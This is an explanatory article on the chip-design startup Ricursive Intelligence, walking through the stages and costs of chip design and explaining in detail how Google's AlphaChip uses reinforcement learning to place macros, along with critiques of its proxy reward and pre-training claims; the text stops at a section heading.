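# Ricursive Intelligence and the use of AI to shorten chip design

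## What Ricursive Intelligence is and how a chip is designed

Ricursive Intelligence is a company in Palo Alto, California, that develops artificial intelligence (AI) for designing computer chips. Anna Goldie, its chief executive, and Azalia Mirhoseini, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2025. They want to cut the time needed to design a custom chip from years to weeks, then use the better chips to train better AI that can design the next ones. Researchers call this kind of cycle recursive self-improvement, which gives the company its name. Goldie explained in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, that the name is spelled with "Ri" because those are the company's initials.

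### Founders and funding

Goldie and Mirhoseini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, on the same day and left on the same day, by Goldie's account in AIChief's *Ricursive Intelligence's $335M Surge*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch profile. They did the same at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where they were early employees, and then returned to Google. Goldie studied for her doctorate at Stanford University. Mirhoseini is an assistant professor of computer science there and runs the Scaling Intelligence lab, according to her homepage, *Azalia Mirhoseini*, which also lists Google DeepMind among her former employers. At Google the two led AlphaChip, software that learns to arrange the components of a chip. Google has used it to design several generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs its AI models.

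Ricursive launched publicly on December 2, 2025, announcing that it had raised $35 million in a seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital led the round, which valued the company at $750 million. In January 2026, Ricursive raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, including the new money. Lightspeed Venture Partners led this round, and the other investors included DST Global, Felicis Ventures and the venture arm of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Ricursive on the deal.

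Ricursive had no product on general sale, so investors were paying for its people and their record at Google. The analyst Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, put the staff at fewer than ten in January 2026. In its Design Automation Conference (DAC) profile, *Ricursive*, the company credits its team with AlphaChip and three papers that won best-paper awards in 2023, 2025 and 2026. At least the earliest of those papers is older than the company, which later hired the paper's first author.

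Press reports from February 2026 profiled Ricursive after it had launched, and they can mislead about dates. AIChief's article, for example, puts the $300 million round four months after the launch, but the gap was less than two months. Ricursive is also a different company from the similarly named Recursive Superintelligence, which is led by the language-processing researcher Richard Socher and works on AI that improves its own code. TechCrunch's *AI chip startup Ricursive hits $4B valuation two months after launch* warned readers about the two names when Socher was also seeking funding at a valuation of about $4 billion. His company has since raised $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation, according to one of its investors in GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

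### From an idea to a netlist

Each stage of chip design passes its output to the next, but a problem found in a late stage regularly sends work back to the earliest ones. Engineers often picture the process as a waterfall, the term used in SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, which is a little misleading because it leaves out this rework. Much of the time that Ricursive hopes to save is spent on it.

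Suppose a company wants a chip for running its own language model in data centres. Such a chip is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), designed for one purpose or one family of tasks. The project starts from the workload (here, the model's calculations), a power budget, a price and a date. A small group of architects turns these into a specification that sets how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit next to them and how fast the chip must exchange data with neighbouring chips. They test their choices on a software model that estimates speed long before any circuit exists. This stage usually takes months, and it is when design changes cost least. But the architects have to guess at area and power, and the guesses can be wrong. If the memory later turns out to need a fifth more room than they allowed, they must shrink it, remove some arithmetic units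 or accept a larger, more expensive chip.

Logic designers then write code that describes the chip at the register-transfer level (RTL). The code specifies what values the chip stores and how it computes the next ones at each tick of its clock. A typical unit in an AI chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total once per tick, which a designer can express in a few lines. Teams reuse code from their earlier chips and license standard parts, such as memory interfaces, from other firms. Even so, writing the code takes many months, and designers keep revising it as colleagues find mistakes.

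Those colleagues are verification engineers, who check that the RTL matches the specification. Mostly they simulate the code on test inputs and compare the results with a reference model. They can't test every input, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸. Instead, they list the situations that matter and track coverage, the share of those situations that the tests have exercised. They also prove some properties mathematically and load the design onto special hardware that imitates the chip fast enough to run real software. When they find a bug, the logic designers have to change the code, which can introduce new bugs.

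Verification runs alongside nearly all the other stages and takes more time than any of them. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 work on chips like the one in this example and the rest on chips that users can rewire after manufacture. Most projects were behind schedule, and verification took roughly half of project time, so a tool that made everything else instant could at best cut project time by about half.

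Synthesis turns the RTL into a circuit. The engineer supplies the code, the clock speed the chip must reach, and a library of standard cells, which are small logic components, such as gates, whose size and speed the factory has measured. A commercial program picks and connects cells that together compute what the code describes. The program usually comes from Synopsys or Cadence, which dominate the market for electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Its output is a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the wires, or nets, that join them. Engineers used to handle the gates themselves, and SemiAnalysis credits synthesis with a multi-million-fold increase in the complexity a team can manage. One run on one part of a chip takes hours. Engineers repeat it often, partly because the program has to estimate the delay of wires that nobody has laid yet, and its choice of cells is wrong when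 the real wires turn out longer.

### From a netlist to a layout

A netlist has no geometry. Physical design gives it one, and this is the part of the process where AlphaChip worked.

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks for physical design. Goldie told Sequoia Capital that Google's TPU team uses dozens of blocks, each assigned to an engineer or small team that is held responsible if it fails. Mirhoseini added that a single block can have millions of components. Nearly all of them are standard cells. The rest are macros, which are large ready-made components, usually memories, that the engineer places as single pieces.

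Floorplanning comes first. The designers fix the outline of each block, then use the outline, the netlist and the points where wires enter the block to decide where its macros go. Assigning just 20 macros to 20 slots allows 20! arrangements, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, far more than the trillions of combinations that SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) cites for a whole processor. After the macros are positioned, placement software fits the millions of standard cells into the remaining space. The word "placement" often covers both steps.

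To compare two placements before the wires exist, engineers need an estimate of wirelength, the total length of the wires. The usual one draws the smallest box around all the components on a net and takes half its perimeter:

half-perimeter wirelength = (x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)

A net that joins components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) therefore counts as 3 + 4 = 7 units, and the block's total is the sum over all its nets. Length matters because a chip uses energy whenever it changes the voltage on a wire. That power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage, and f is how often the wire switches. Capacitance grows with length, so a longer wire uses more power. It also delays the signal more.

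A good layout needs more than short wires, as the founders learned when they showed the TPU engineers their first results. They had trained their system to reduce half-perimeter wirelength, the measure used in the academic papers they had read, and Goldie recalls that the engineers "were actually kind of angry at us". The engineers wanted to know the length of the wires after routing, the number of signals that would arrive late, the power, the area and the congestion. Congestion is the demand for wires in a region compared with the room for them. If a region has room for 100 wires and the placement needs 120, either 20 have to go around, which makes them longer and slower, or the layout cannot work.

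Engineers judge the finished layout by its power, performance (chiefly the clock speed it can sustain) and area, or PPA. Improving one tends to worsen the others. For instance, a stronger cell switches faster but takes more power and area. A team can map the possible trade-offs by producing many layouts of the same block, but according to Goldie, each layout would have taken human designers weeks.

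Estimates of how long physical design takes vary with what people count. Sequoia says floorplanning takes months, while AIChief says human designers spend a year or more on a layout. Both can be right if the longer figure includes everything up to the finished layout.

After placement, a tool builds a tree of wires and amplifying cells that carries the clock signal to all the block's registers, the small stores that hold values between ticks, so that they take in new values at almost the same moment wherever they sit. Routing then gives every remaining net a path through a stack of metal layers without letting any two nets touch. The result is a complete drawing of the block. Software does nearly all of this, in hours or days for a block, and a physical designer reads the reports and decides what to change. If the wires do not fit, the designer spreads out the cells or returns to the floorplan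 and moves a macro.

With real wires in place, the team can find out whether the block is fast enough. It uses static timing analysis, which adds up the delays along each signal path without simulating the circuit. The result for each path is its slack:

slack = time by which the signal must arrive − time at which it arrives

A chip with a 2-gigahertz clock has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per tick. If a signal must be ready within those 500 picoseconds and takes 530, its slack is −30 picoseconds, and the chip will compute wrong results at that speed. Timing closure means removing all negative slack. The designer can substitute a stronger cell, move two cells closer together or add an amplifier on a long wire, but every change shifts or slows something nearby and may give another path negative slack. If local repairs fail, a logic designer has to split the calculation over two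 ticks. This changes the RTL, so verification, synthesis and placement start again for that part of the chip.

In *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence*, Chahal, Mhatre and Cader (2026), the partners who led Lightspeed's investment, regard this repetition as the central problem. They write that most of the money in chip development goes to labour, and that the labour consists of people reworking a design "over and over again" until it meets all its constraints at once. As investors, they have an interest in that diagnosis, but it fits well with how timing closure works, since nobody can tell in advance how many rounds a block will need.

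### Sign-off, manufacture and testing

Sign-off is the set of checks that a design must pass before manufacture. Specialists rerun the timing analysis with the most accurate and slowest tools for many "corners", which are combinations of temperature, voltage and variation in the factory. They also confirm that the drawing matches the netlist, that it obeys the factory's rules on the width and spacing of shapes, and that the supply wires can carry the current. This takes weeks if little goes wrong. Physical designers repair any failures, trying at this late stage not to disturb anything else.

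The company then sends the finished drawing to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for the chip's layers. Manufacturing and packaging take months more, and better design software does not shorten them. Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff (2023) built an open model of the time from tape-out through packaging and proposed that architects treat supply chain conditions as a design constraint from the start. The manufacturing process chosen in the first weeks of a project affects how long the company waits for finished chips.

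When the first chips return, engineers power them up in a laboratory, run software on them and look for faults. Software can sometimes work around a fault. Otherwise the team corrects the design, orders new masks and waits for another batch, a process called a respin. Respins have become normal. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents working on ASICs and similar chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, according to a post by Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification.

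Five percent of 320 people is only 16, so the exact figure deserves little weight, and Siemens has an interest in the results because it sells verification tools. But the fall is large, and the company recruited respondents in the same way in both years. Foster does not claim to know the cause. Errors in the logic remain a major reason for respins, but respondents also blamed firmware (the software built into the chip), power, clocking, timing, safety and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even when every block is correct and every check has passed. Two teams may each have verified their own part under assumptions that do not hold when the parts run together. This is a problem for any plan to automate design one block at a time, because improving a block's layout does not correct a misunderstanding between two teams.

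### What a design costs and how long it takes

Manufacturing was once the expensive part of making a chip. David Wentzlaff, a computer engineer at Princeton, says in Princeton Engineering's *Open-source platform breaks a bottleneck for high-tech chip design* (2023) that the expense has shifted towards exploring, integrating and verifying designs. The most widely repeated estimates of design cost come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* gives IBS's estimates for three generations of manufacturing process, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* adds a fourth. The industry labels these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), by the component vendor VBsemi, repeats a figure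 from the chip company Marvell for an older process.

| Process | IBS estimate of design cost | Marvell's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | – | $42.8 million |
| 7 nm | $222.3 million | $249 million |
| 5 nm | $436.3 million | $449 million |
| 3 nm | $650 million | $581 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million | $724 million |

The two columns are probably not independent, given how closely they agree at 2 nm. IBS made its 3 nm estimate before any factory produced 3 nm chips, so it was a forecast.

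People who work with chip start-ups think that numbers of this size are badly inflated. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* that several start-ups it worked with made chips on a 7 nm process for $50 million to $75 million, including software, design and tape-out, which is between a quarter and a third of the IBS figure. Part of the gap may be because the IBS estimate for 2 nm assumes a fairly large chip, while a start-up can choose a simpler one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below* is more cautious and says that the cost from design to working silicon "can easily top $100 million". It seems safest to assume that a leading-edge design costs between many tens of millions and several hundred million dollars, and that how ambitious the chip is and how the costs are counted matter as much as the process.

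How the cost is divided matters as much for Ricursive as the total. Of the $725 million that IBS estimates for a 2 nm chip, about $314 million is for software and $154 million for verification. The software is code that customers need to use the chip, and faster placement or timing analysis does not speed up writing it. If a tool halved every cost except software, the total would fall by about $205 million, or 28 percent. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* divides the cost differently, attributing 50 to 70 percent to human labour and 5 to 15 percent to EDA tools. Its totals of $450 million to $500 million at 5 nm and $600 million to $650 million at 3 nm look like rounded versions of the estimates in the table.

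The evidence for design times is weaker than the evidence for costs. Sequoia gives 12 to 24 months for mature processes and 18 to 36 months for 5 nm or 3 nm. Lightspeed's partners write of "upwards of two to three years" for the most powerful chips, and Peddie quotes Goldie as saying two to three years. Sequoia, Lightspeed's partners and Goldie all have a financial or professional stake in the claim that design is too slow. Still, the range is plausible for a project that needs months of architecture, many months of overlapping RTL and verification, and repeated rounds of physical design. Most projects in the Siemens survey were also behind schedule.

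Chip designers are under pressure from the size of chips as well as from deadlines. AMD's MI455X, a recent AI chip, has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 separate pieces of silicon for its logic. SemiAnalysis argues that no company can design something on that scale just by hiring more engineers, who are scarce anyway. Sequoia cites reports from August 2024 that a delay of several months in Nvidia's Blackwell chips could cost more than $10 billion in revenue in 2025. Saving a month on a chip that important may be worth more than its whole design budget.

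### Ricursive's two loops

According to its founders, Ricursive addresses this repetition with two nested loops. The inner loop consists of design tools that lay out a circuit or measure a layout in a small fraction of the time standard software needs. In the outer loop, an AI proposes a design, receives a score for it, and adjusts its parameters to improve the next proposal.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Mirhoseini explained why the company needs fast tools. Large language models (LLMs) will handle the stages that involve text and code, she said, but much of chip design is optimisation over enormous graphs of components and wires. Unless the company builds quick modules for that work, "we can't iterate around them with LLMs". A tool that takes ten seconds to judge a layout allows about 259,000 attempts in a month, compared with 30 for a tool that takes a day. The extra attempts help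 only if the quick score matches the later results from the slow sign-off tools, which is the same difficulty the founders had with half-perimeter wirelength.

The outer loop is supposed to improve with practice. Conventional placement software starts each block from nothing, however many similar blocks it has processed before. Goldie told TechCrunch, in the profile that AIChief rewrote, that Ricursive's system will "learn across different chips", so that each design improves its work on the next. This is in some tension with what she told Sequoia, which was that customers are willing to share their designs but the company does not want to train its models on them, because it wants to keep each customer's data private and separate from the others'. She does not find the open-source designs interesting enough either. Most of the training data will therefore have to be synthetic, generated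 by the company itself, and the plan depends on whether what the system learns from it carries over to real chips.

Goldie also wants the outer loop to work across stages rather than replace them one at a time. In an ordinary project, a physical designer who cannot fix a slow path has to ask a logic designer for a change, then wait for the new RTL to go through verification and synthesis. A system that could edit the RTL, rerun the later steps in minutes and check the slack would remove most of that wait, although a person or a tool would still have to verify the edit.

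The company has trained its own model for the language part of the outer loop. Ricursive Intelligence reports in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* that an internal variant of Ripple-65B powers its chip design platform. It has released a general-purpose version for anyone to download but has not released the chip design variant.

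## How AlphaChip learns to place the blocks of a chip

AlphaChip treats circuit layout as a game in which a neural network places one component per turn and gets a score after placing them all. The network improves over many games, and some of that improvement carries over to circuits it wasn't trained on. Ricursive's outer loop is based on the same idea.

Mirhoseini told Sequoia Capital that the project began in 2018, after an earlier one in which she and Goldie assigned the parts of a neural network to the chips that would run them. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), a preprint, first described the method. A revised version, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), appeared in *Nature*. The method did not get the name AlphaChip until 2024.

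In both papers, human designers arrange whole blocks, and the network places the macros inside a single block. Each Google block in the 2021 paper has up to a few hundred macros. The network was given the macros because they are harder to place than standard cells. A standard cell is so small that a mathematical solver can treat it as a point, whereas a macro such as a memory takes up significant space and restricts everything around it.

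### Building a layout one macro at a time

AlphaChip starts from the block's netlist and outline, and simplifies the problem before placing anything. A program called hMETIS groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, cutting as few nets as it can so that closely connected cells stay together. AlphaChip also divides the block's area, or canvas, into a grid of at most 128 rows and 128 columns. The experiments used about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, or roughly 900 grid cells.

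AlphaChip places macros from largest to smallest, because a large macro left until late may not fit in any remaining gap. For macros of equal size, it follows the order of connections in the circuit, so it tends to place connected macros one after another.

On each turn, the network gives every grid cell a probability, and the program places the macro's centre on one of those cells. Many cells are illegal because the macro would overlap another one, cover a strip reserved for clock wiring, or fill part of the canvas beyond a density limit of 60 percent. A mask, a grid of ones and zeros, sets the probability of these cells to zero. If the network gives three cells probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask rules out the first, the other two are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. The 2020 version always took the most probable legal cell, while the 2021 version draws one at random according to the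 probabilities, so repeated attempts produce different layouts.

Mirhoseini and colleagues chose to place the macros one at a time, although a network could in principle choose all the positions at once, because taking turns makes the constraints easy to enforce. The program can update the mask after each macro, so the next choice takes account of all the earlier ones.

After AlphaChip places the last macro, a separate and much older kind of algorithm places the clusters of standard cells. This force-directed method models the nets as springs. Each spring pulls its two ends together with a force equal to the weight of the connection times the distance between them, and overlapping components push each other apart. The program moves every cluster a limited distance in the direction of the total force on it, recalculates the forces, and repeats. It scores the layout after this process ends.

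Once training has produced a good layout, the software shifts the macros slightly to line up with the block's power wiring and fixes them there. A commercial tool then places the standard cells individually instead of in clusters and measures the result.

### The reward

The score is what reinforcement learning calls a reward. It is zero after every macro except the last, when the program computes

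R = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Lower values of all three terms are better, so the minus signs give better layouts higher scores. The same sum without the minus signs is called the proxy cost. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count compared with wirelength, and the 2021 paper sets both to 0.01.

AlphaChip measures wirelength by half-perimeter, with two adjustments. It adds 1 to the width and height of each net's bounding box, which counts grid cells instead of distances. It also multiplies each net's half-perimeter by a factor that grows with the number of components, because the box underestimates the wire needed for a net with many components. It then normalises the total.

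This example shows the effect of a single move on a grid of six columns and six rows. Macro A is at (1, 1), cluster P is at (1, 3), cluster Q is at (3, 1), and input pin R is at (6, 5). Macro M belongs to three nets and starts at (5, 5). Moving M to (2, 2), with everything else held still and without the two adjustments, changes the half-perimeters as follows.

| Net | Components | M at (5, 5) | M at (2, 2) |
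|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, A | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | M, P, Q | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | M, R | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Total | | 17 | 13 |

The move saves 4 units, or 24 percent, although it makes the third net seven times as long. Adding 1 to each side of each box would raise both totals by 6, so the saving would still be 4 units. If the third net carries the slowest signal in the block, the move may cause the block to miss its target clock speed, even though it reduces the total wirelength. Wirelength doesn't reflect this risk because it adds up all the nets without regard to their timing.

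To calculate congestion, the program draws a quick, fixed route for every net and records how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity the routes use, counting horizontal and vertical wires separately. It smooths these figures over neighbouring cells, then averages the most crowded 10 percent, which is 90 cells on a grid of 900. A layout with plenty of free space can therefore still score badly if its wires crowd into one corner.

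Density is how much of a grid cell's area the components fill. The 2020 version used it only in the mask, as a limit that no layout may exceed. The 2021 version kept the mask and added density to the reward, so that spreading components out raises the reward even where density is already within the limit.

The weights have a large effect on what the network learns. The team tested its method on Ariane, an open-source processor core that has 133 macros in their version. Unitygrid's *AlphaChip*, a copy of the documentation that accompanies Google's code, gives the average costs over eight of the 2021 runs as 0.1198 for wirelength, 0.9718 for congestion and 0.5729 for density. With both weights at 0.01, the proxy cost is

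0.1198 + 0.01 × 0.9718 + 0.01 × 0.5729 ≈ 0.135

Wirelength makes up almost 90 percent of this score. Cutting wirelength by a tenth improves the score about 12 times as much as cutting congestion by a tenth, so at these settings the network was still mostly minimising wirelength. When Mirhoseini and colleagues varied the congestion weight on one Google block, they found the best compromise at 0.1, ten times the value in the main experiments. Higher weights lengthened the wires without reducing congestion much further.

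### Why the network trains on a proxy

The final measurements from a commercial tool would make a better reward than these estimates, but the tool can take up to 72 hours to produce them, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scored layouts. Scoring 10,000 layouts at 72 hours each, one after another, would take 82 years. AlphaChip's developers therefore wanted a score that could be computed in a few milliseconds and would tend to rise and fall with the tool's measurements. The resulting system is fast enough to be workable. The engineer Groeneveld estimated from the published details that it needs roughly a second per layout, or around 25,000 layouts in a six-hour run.

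The proxy took its final form partly because the TPU engineers objected to half-perimeter wirelength as the only measure. Goldie told Sequoia Capital that she and Mirhoseini then worked with the engineers to approximate the costs the engineers cared about. Mustafa Yazgan, a member of the TPU team and later a co-author of both papers, wrote fast functions for estimating congestion. The researchers trained the network on the new costs, ran the finished layouts through the commercial tool, and showed the engineers that layouts with better proxy scores tended to have better final measurements. They presented new data to the team every week for about two years. This is the founders' own account, but it is consistent with the published reward, which combines half-perimeter wirelength with terms that physical designers look at.

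### The networks that read a netlist and choose a position

A netlist is a graph, and its size and shape differ from block to block. The Google team built a neural network for this kind of input and called it Edge-GNN, short for edge-based graph neural network. It describes each macro and each cluster with a list of 32 numbers, which it first computes from the component's type, width, height and position. It then repeats two updates:

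connection between i and j = f(numbers for i, numbers for j, weight of the connection)

numbers for i = average over all of i's connections

Here f is a small neural network with 65 inputs (32 + 32 + 1) and 32 outputs, and training determines what it computes. After one round of updates, a component's numbers carry information about its direct neighbours. After two rounds they also carry information about the neighbours' neighbours, and so on.

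Components count as neighbours if a signal passes through at most four registers between them. The connection has strength 1 if there are no registers between them, and each register halves it. This makes sense for timing, because a signal gets a fresh clock tick after each register, so the distance between the components matters less. AlphaChip's developers noticed that the system tends to place macros close together when they lie on the same data path. They suspect that the repeated averaging is the reason, since it gives such macros similar numbers and the system therefore makes similar choices for them.

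The team first trained Edge-GNN to predict how well a given layout would score, a simpler task than placement. This required many layouts of varying quality, so they trained a basic placement network on each of five TPU blocks and saved 2,000 layouts per block at different points in training, from nearly random early ones to good late ones. They used these 10,000 examples to compare designs for the prediction network and kept the one that predicted scores most accurately on unfamiliar netlists. They then removed the last layer, which made the prediction, and used the rest to process netlists for the placement system.

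Before placing a macro, the system combines a summary of the whole block, the 32 numbers for that macro, and general facts such as the number of nets and the wiring capacity of the manufacturing process. Two further networks use the result. The policy network turns it into a picture of 4 × 4 cells and doubles the picture's width and height five times, to 128 × 128. The values in the enlarged picture are the probabilities of placing the macro in each grid cell. The mask blanks out illegal cells and, if the grid is smaller than 128 × 128, the part of the picture outside it. The value network produces a single number, its estimate of the finished layout's reward.

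### How the network learns from its scores

The value network's estimate gives the system something to compare a score with. If the estimate was −0.15 and the layout earned −0.13, the layout turned out better than expected, and training should make its choices more likely. The difference between result and expectation is called the advantage. The team used a standard method, proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the networks to increase the average of

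min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

In this formula, A is the estimated advantage of a choice, and r is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the network previously chose a certain grid cell 10 percent of the time. If the choice turned out well, the formula rewards raising the probability to 12 percent but adds no reward beyond that, which keeps one lucky batch of layouts from changing the network's choices drastically.

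The program can apply this rule to more than one circuit by averaging the reward over a set of netlists, which is how pre-training works. The network trains on blocks from earlier designs, and what it learns becomes the starting point for a new block. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the training blocks for TPUs come from previous generations and include memory controllers, data buffers and the circuits that link parts of a chip or several chips. The system can then place a new block without further training, which the researchers call zero-shot placement, or continue training on that block, which they call fine-tuning.

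The 2021 paper gives the resources for each stage. A worker in this table is one graphics processor (GPU) with ten ordinary processors.

| Stage | Blocks in training | Workers | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, largest set | 20 | 20 | 48 hours | 960 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 16 | up to 6 hours | up to 96 |
| Zero-shot placement | none | 1 GPU only | under 1 second | almost none |

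Pre-training therefore takes as much computing as ten full fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning often ends early, because it stops after two hours without an improvement of at least half a percent.

### What pre-training gained

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested pre-training on four TPU blocks and on Ariane, leaving the test block out of the training set each time. They compared the pre-trained network's layouts, both without fine-tuning (zero-shot) and after 2 and 12 hours of it, with layouts from a network trained on the test block alone for 24 hours. The network trained from scratch still scored worse after 24 hours than the pre-trained one did after 12. On Ariane, the pre-trained network reached its final quality more than 30 hours sooner. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that in the same experiment, a network trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the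 quality the pre-trained network reached in 6, which agrees with the eightfold saving in the preprint. If each of those runs used 16 workers, cutting 30 hours from a block saves 480 GPU-hours, and two blocks save enough to make up for the GPU time spent on pre-training.

The team also pre-trained the network on sets of 2, 5 and 20 blocks, each containing the smaller sets. The network produced better layouts of a new test block with each larger set, both before fine-tuning and after equal amounts of it. With only two blocks, it soon began to memorise them, and its layouts of the test block got worse as pre-training continued. This took much longer with 20 blocks.

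The network's layouts show part of what it learned. In an animation in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020), the pre-trained network places Ariane's macros near the edges from the start and leaves the middle open for the standard cells, which shortens the wires between the macros and the cells. The untrained network starts with a random scatter and needs many hours to reach the same arrangement. *Circuit Training*, a set of slides by the Google researcher Guadarrama, reports that training from scratch takes tens of thousands of iterations, compared with hundreds after pre-training.

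These results call for caution because they measure only the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a critical study from the University of California San Diego, point out that the 2021 paper never compares pre-trained and untrained networks on final timing, power and area. Four of the five test blocks also came from the same family of chips as the practice blocks, so they are weak evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar design. Ariane is the exception, but after Google improved its code, training on Ariane from scratch gave average costs of 0.1013, 0.9174 and 0.5502 for wirelength, congestion and density, all lower than the pre-trained averages in the 2021 paper. The gap in wirelength is much larger than the variation between runs, while the other two gaps are within it.

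Better engineering evidently produced as large a gain on this block as pre-training on other chips had. This doesn't refute the value of pre-training, because the comparison is between new code and old, and pre-training might have improved the new results too. The case for pre-training is strongest for speed and for blocks that resemble those in the pre-training set.

### Where the method is weak

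The network gets a single score for each complete layout, which on Ariane covers 133 decisions. If the twentieth macro blocks a wiring channel in an otherwise good layout, the low score counts against all 133 choices, and the network needs many more layouts to learn which one was at fault. The value network only partly solves this problem. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, attribute AlphaChip's need for so many attempts to the late reward, and several later methods give a score after each macro instead. The network also cannot move a macro after placing it, whereas a human designer would do so after noticing a mistake.

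The grid is coarse. If a block 1.5 millimetres wide is divided into 30 columns, each column is 50 micrometres wide. A macro's centre can only sit in the middle of a column, so two macros that should touch may end up with a useless strip between them. A finer grid would allow better positions but give the network more options to learn about. According to the AlphaChip paper, the choice of grid affects both the difficulty of the task and the quality of the final placement. The clusters add another error, because the program calculates every wire as if it started from the middle of a cluster, wherever the real cell will be.

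The 2021 version did not choose a macro's orientation either, although flipping a macro can bring its pins closer to the cells they connect to. When Google used the method for a real chip, the team afterwards ran a conventional search that made small random changes, partly to correct this. The search shortened the wires by 1.07 percent on average. Leaving the wires that much longer would be tolerable, and the team later replaced the search with a step that takes a few minutes.

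The dependence on the proxy is more serious, because training pushes the network toward whatever the proxy rewards. In an earlier study, Cheng and Kahng's group measured how closely the proxy cost tracked final results, using layouts of Ariane for an old 45 nm process. Goldie and colleagues reprint the figures in their reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the proxy cost correlated weakly with routed wirelength (0.257) and the slack of the worst path (0.200), and almost not at all with power (0.048), total negative slack (0.048) or area (−0.010).

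Goldie and colleagues answer that the correlations are nearly all positive, that the method treats area as fixed, and that language models also train on a noisy substitute for the real goal when they learn to guess the next word. They also object that the study used an old process, for which the weights on congestion and density probably needed changing, and that it left out every layout with a proxy cost above 0.9, which was most of them. The last objection has some merit, since leaving out bad layouts usually makes a correlation look weaker. But the last hours of training are spent choosing among good layouts, where a weak correlation does harm. Results from one block on one old process can't show how well the proxy works for TPUs, but they suggest that the weights need retuning for each process and that the proxy may favour the wrong layout among several good ones. A commercial tool and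 an engineer therefore still have to judge the result.

Chen and colleagues consider the reward the main reason learned placement falls short of experts. Human designers keep related memories together and avoid leaving notches that are hard to use, but nobody has a good formula for these habits. The AlphaChip team built the reward by adding up penalties it could calculate quickly, so the reward left out anything without a fast formula.

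### Circuit Training and the released checkpoint

Google published a version of the code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. AB Open's *Google Research Releases Circuit Training* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Google's TF-Agents team, which builds general software for reinforcement learning, did much of the work. According to the documentation, it first reproduced the published results with the original code, then rewrote the method and reproduced them again.

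In Circuit Training, many copies of the current network build layouts on ordinary processors, while a central learner running on GPUs, sometimes eight or more, collects the scores and updates the network's parameters. With the settings Cheng and colleagues describe, one training run consists of about 200 rounds of 256 layouts, or about 51,000 layouts in all. Additional GPUs save time and can also improve the score. In a test Goldie and colleagues cite, only the largest setup, with eight GPUs, reached the best score, probably because larger batches make each update less noisy.

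The public software differs from the method in the 2021 paper. It can flip macros, and it can hand the standard cells to DREAMPlace, a faster and more accurate placement program that the founders now recommend over the spring model. Cheng and colleagues found other differences that the documentation doesn't stress. The clusters no longer have to sit at the centres of grid cells, and the graph includes only direct connections between components, without the register distances that the paper describes. The grouping program can also group the standard cells differently each time it runs, so two people who start from the same netlist may not train on the same problem.

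Goldie and colleagues call AlphaChip's code fully open-source. All the learning code is readable, but Google supplies two important parts, the spring model and the function that calculates the proxy cost, only as compiled programs, which anyone can run but nobody can easily inspect. The San Diego group had to infer what the proxy function computes by studying its behaviour before writing its own version, which is awkward because the method's results depend so much on the reward. When the group ran Google's code on Google's Ariane example, it got a proxy cost similar to the published one, so outsiders have confirmed that the training works as described at least on that block. Researchers still dispute whether the resulting layouts beat those of rival programs.

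Until 2024, outside users had to start with an untrained network or pre-train it on their own blocks. In September 2024, Google DeepMind announced the name AlphaChip and a checkpoint, a file containing the parameters of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Those blocks remain confidential, so nobody outside Google can repeat the pre-training or check how closely the practice blocks resemble those in a given test. Google also published instructions for pre-training on other designs. Its documentation strongly recommends that users pre-train on their own blocks, because the network learns most from examples similar to the blocks it will place.

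This advice conflicts with Ricursive's plan to train mostly on synthetic circuits. A customer's earlier chips would be the best training data for that customer's next chip.

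## AlphaChip in production and the dispute over its results

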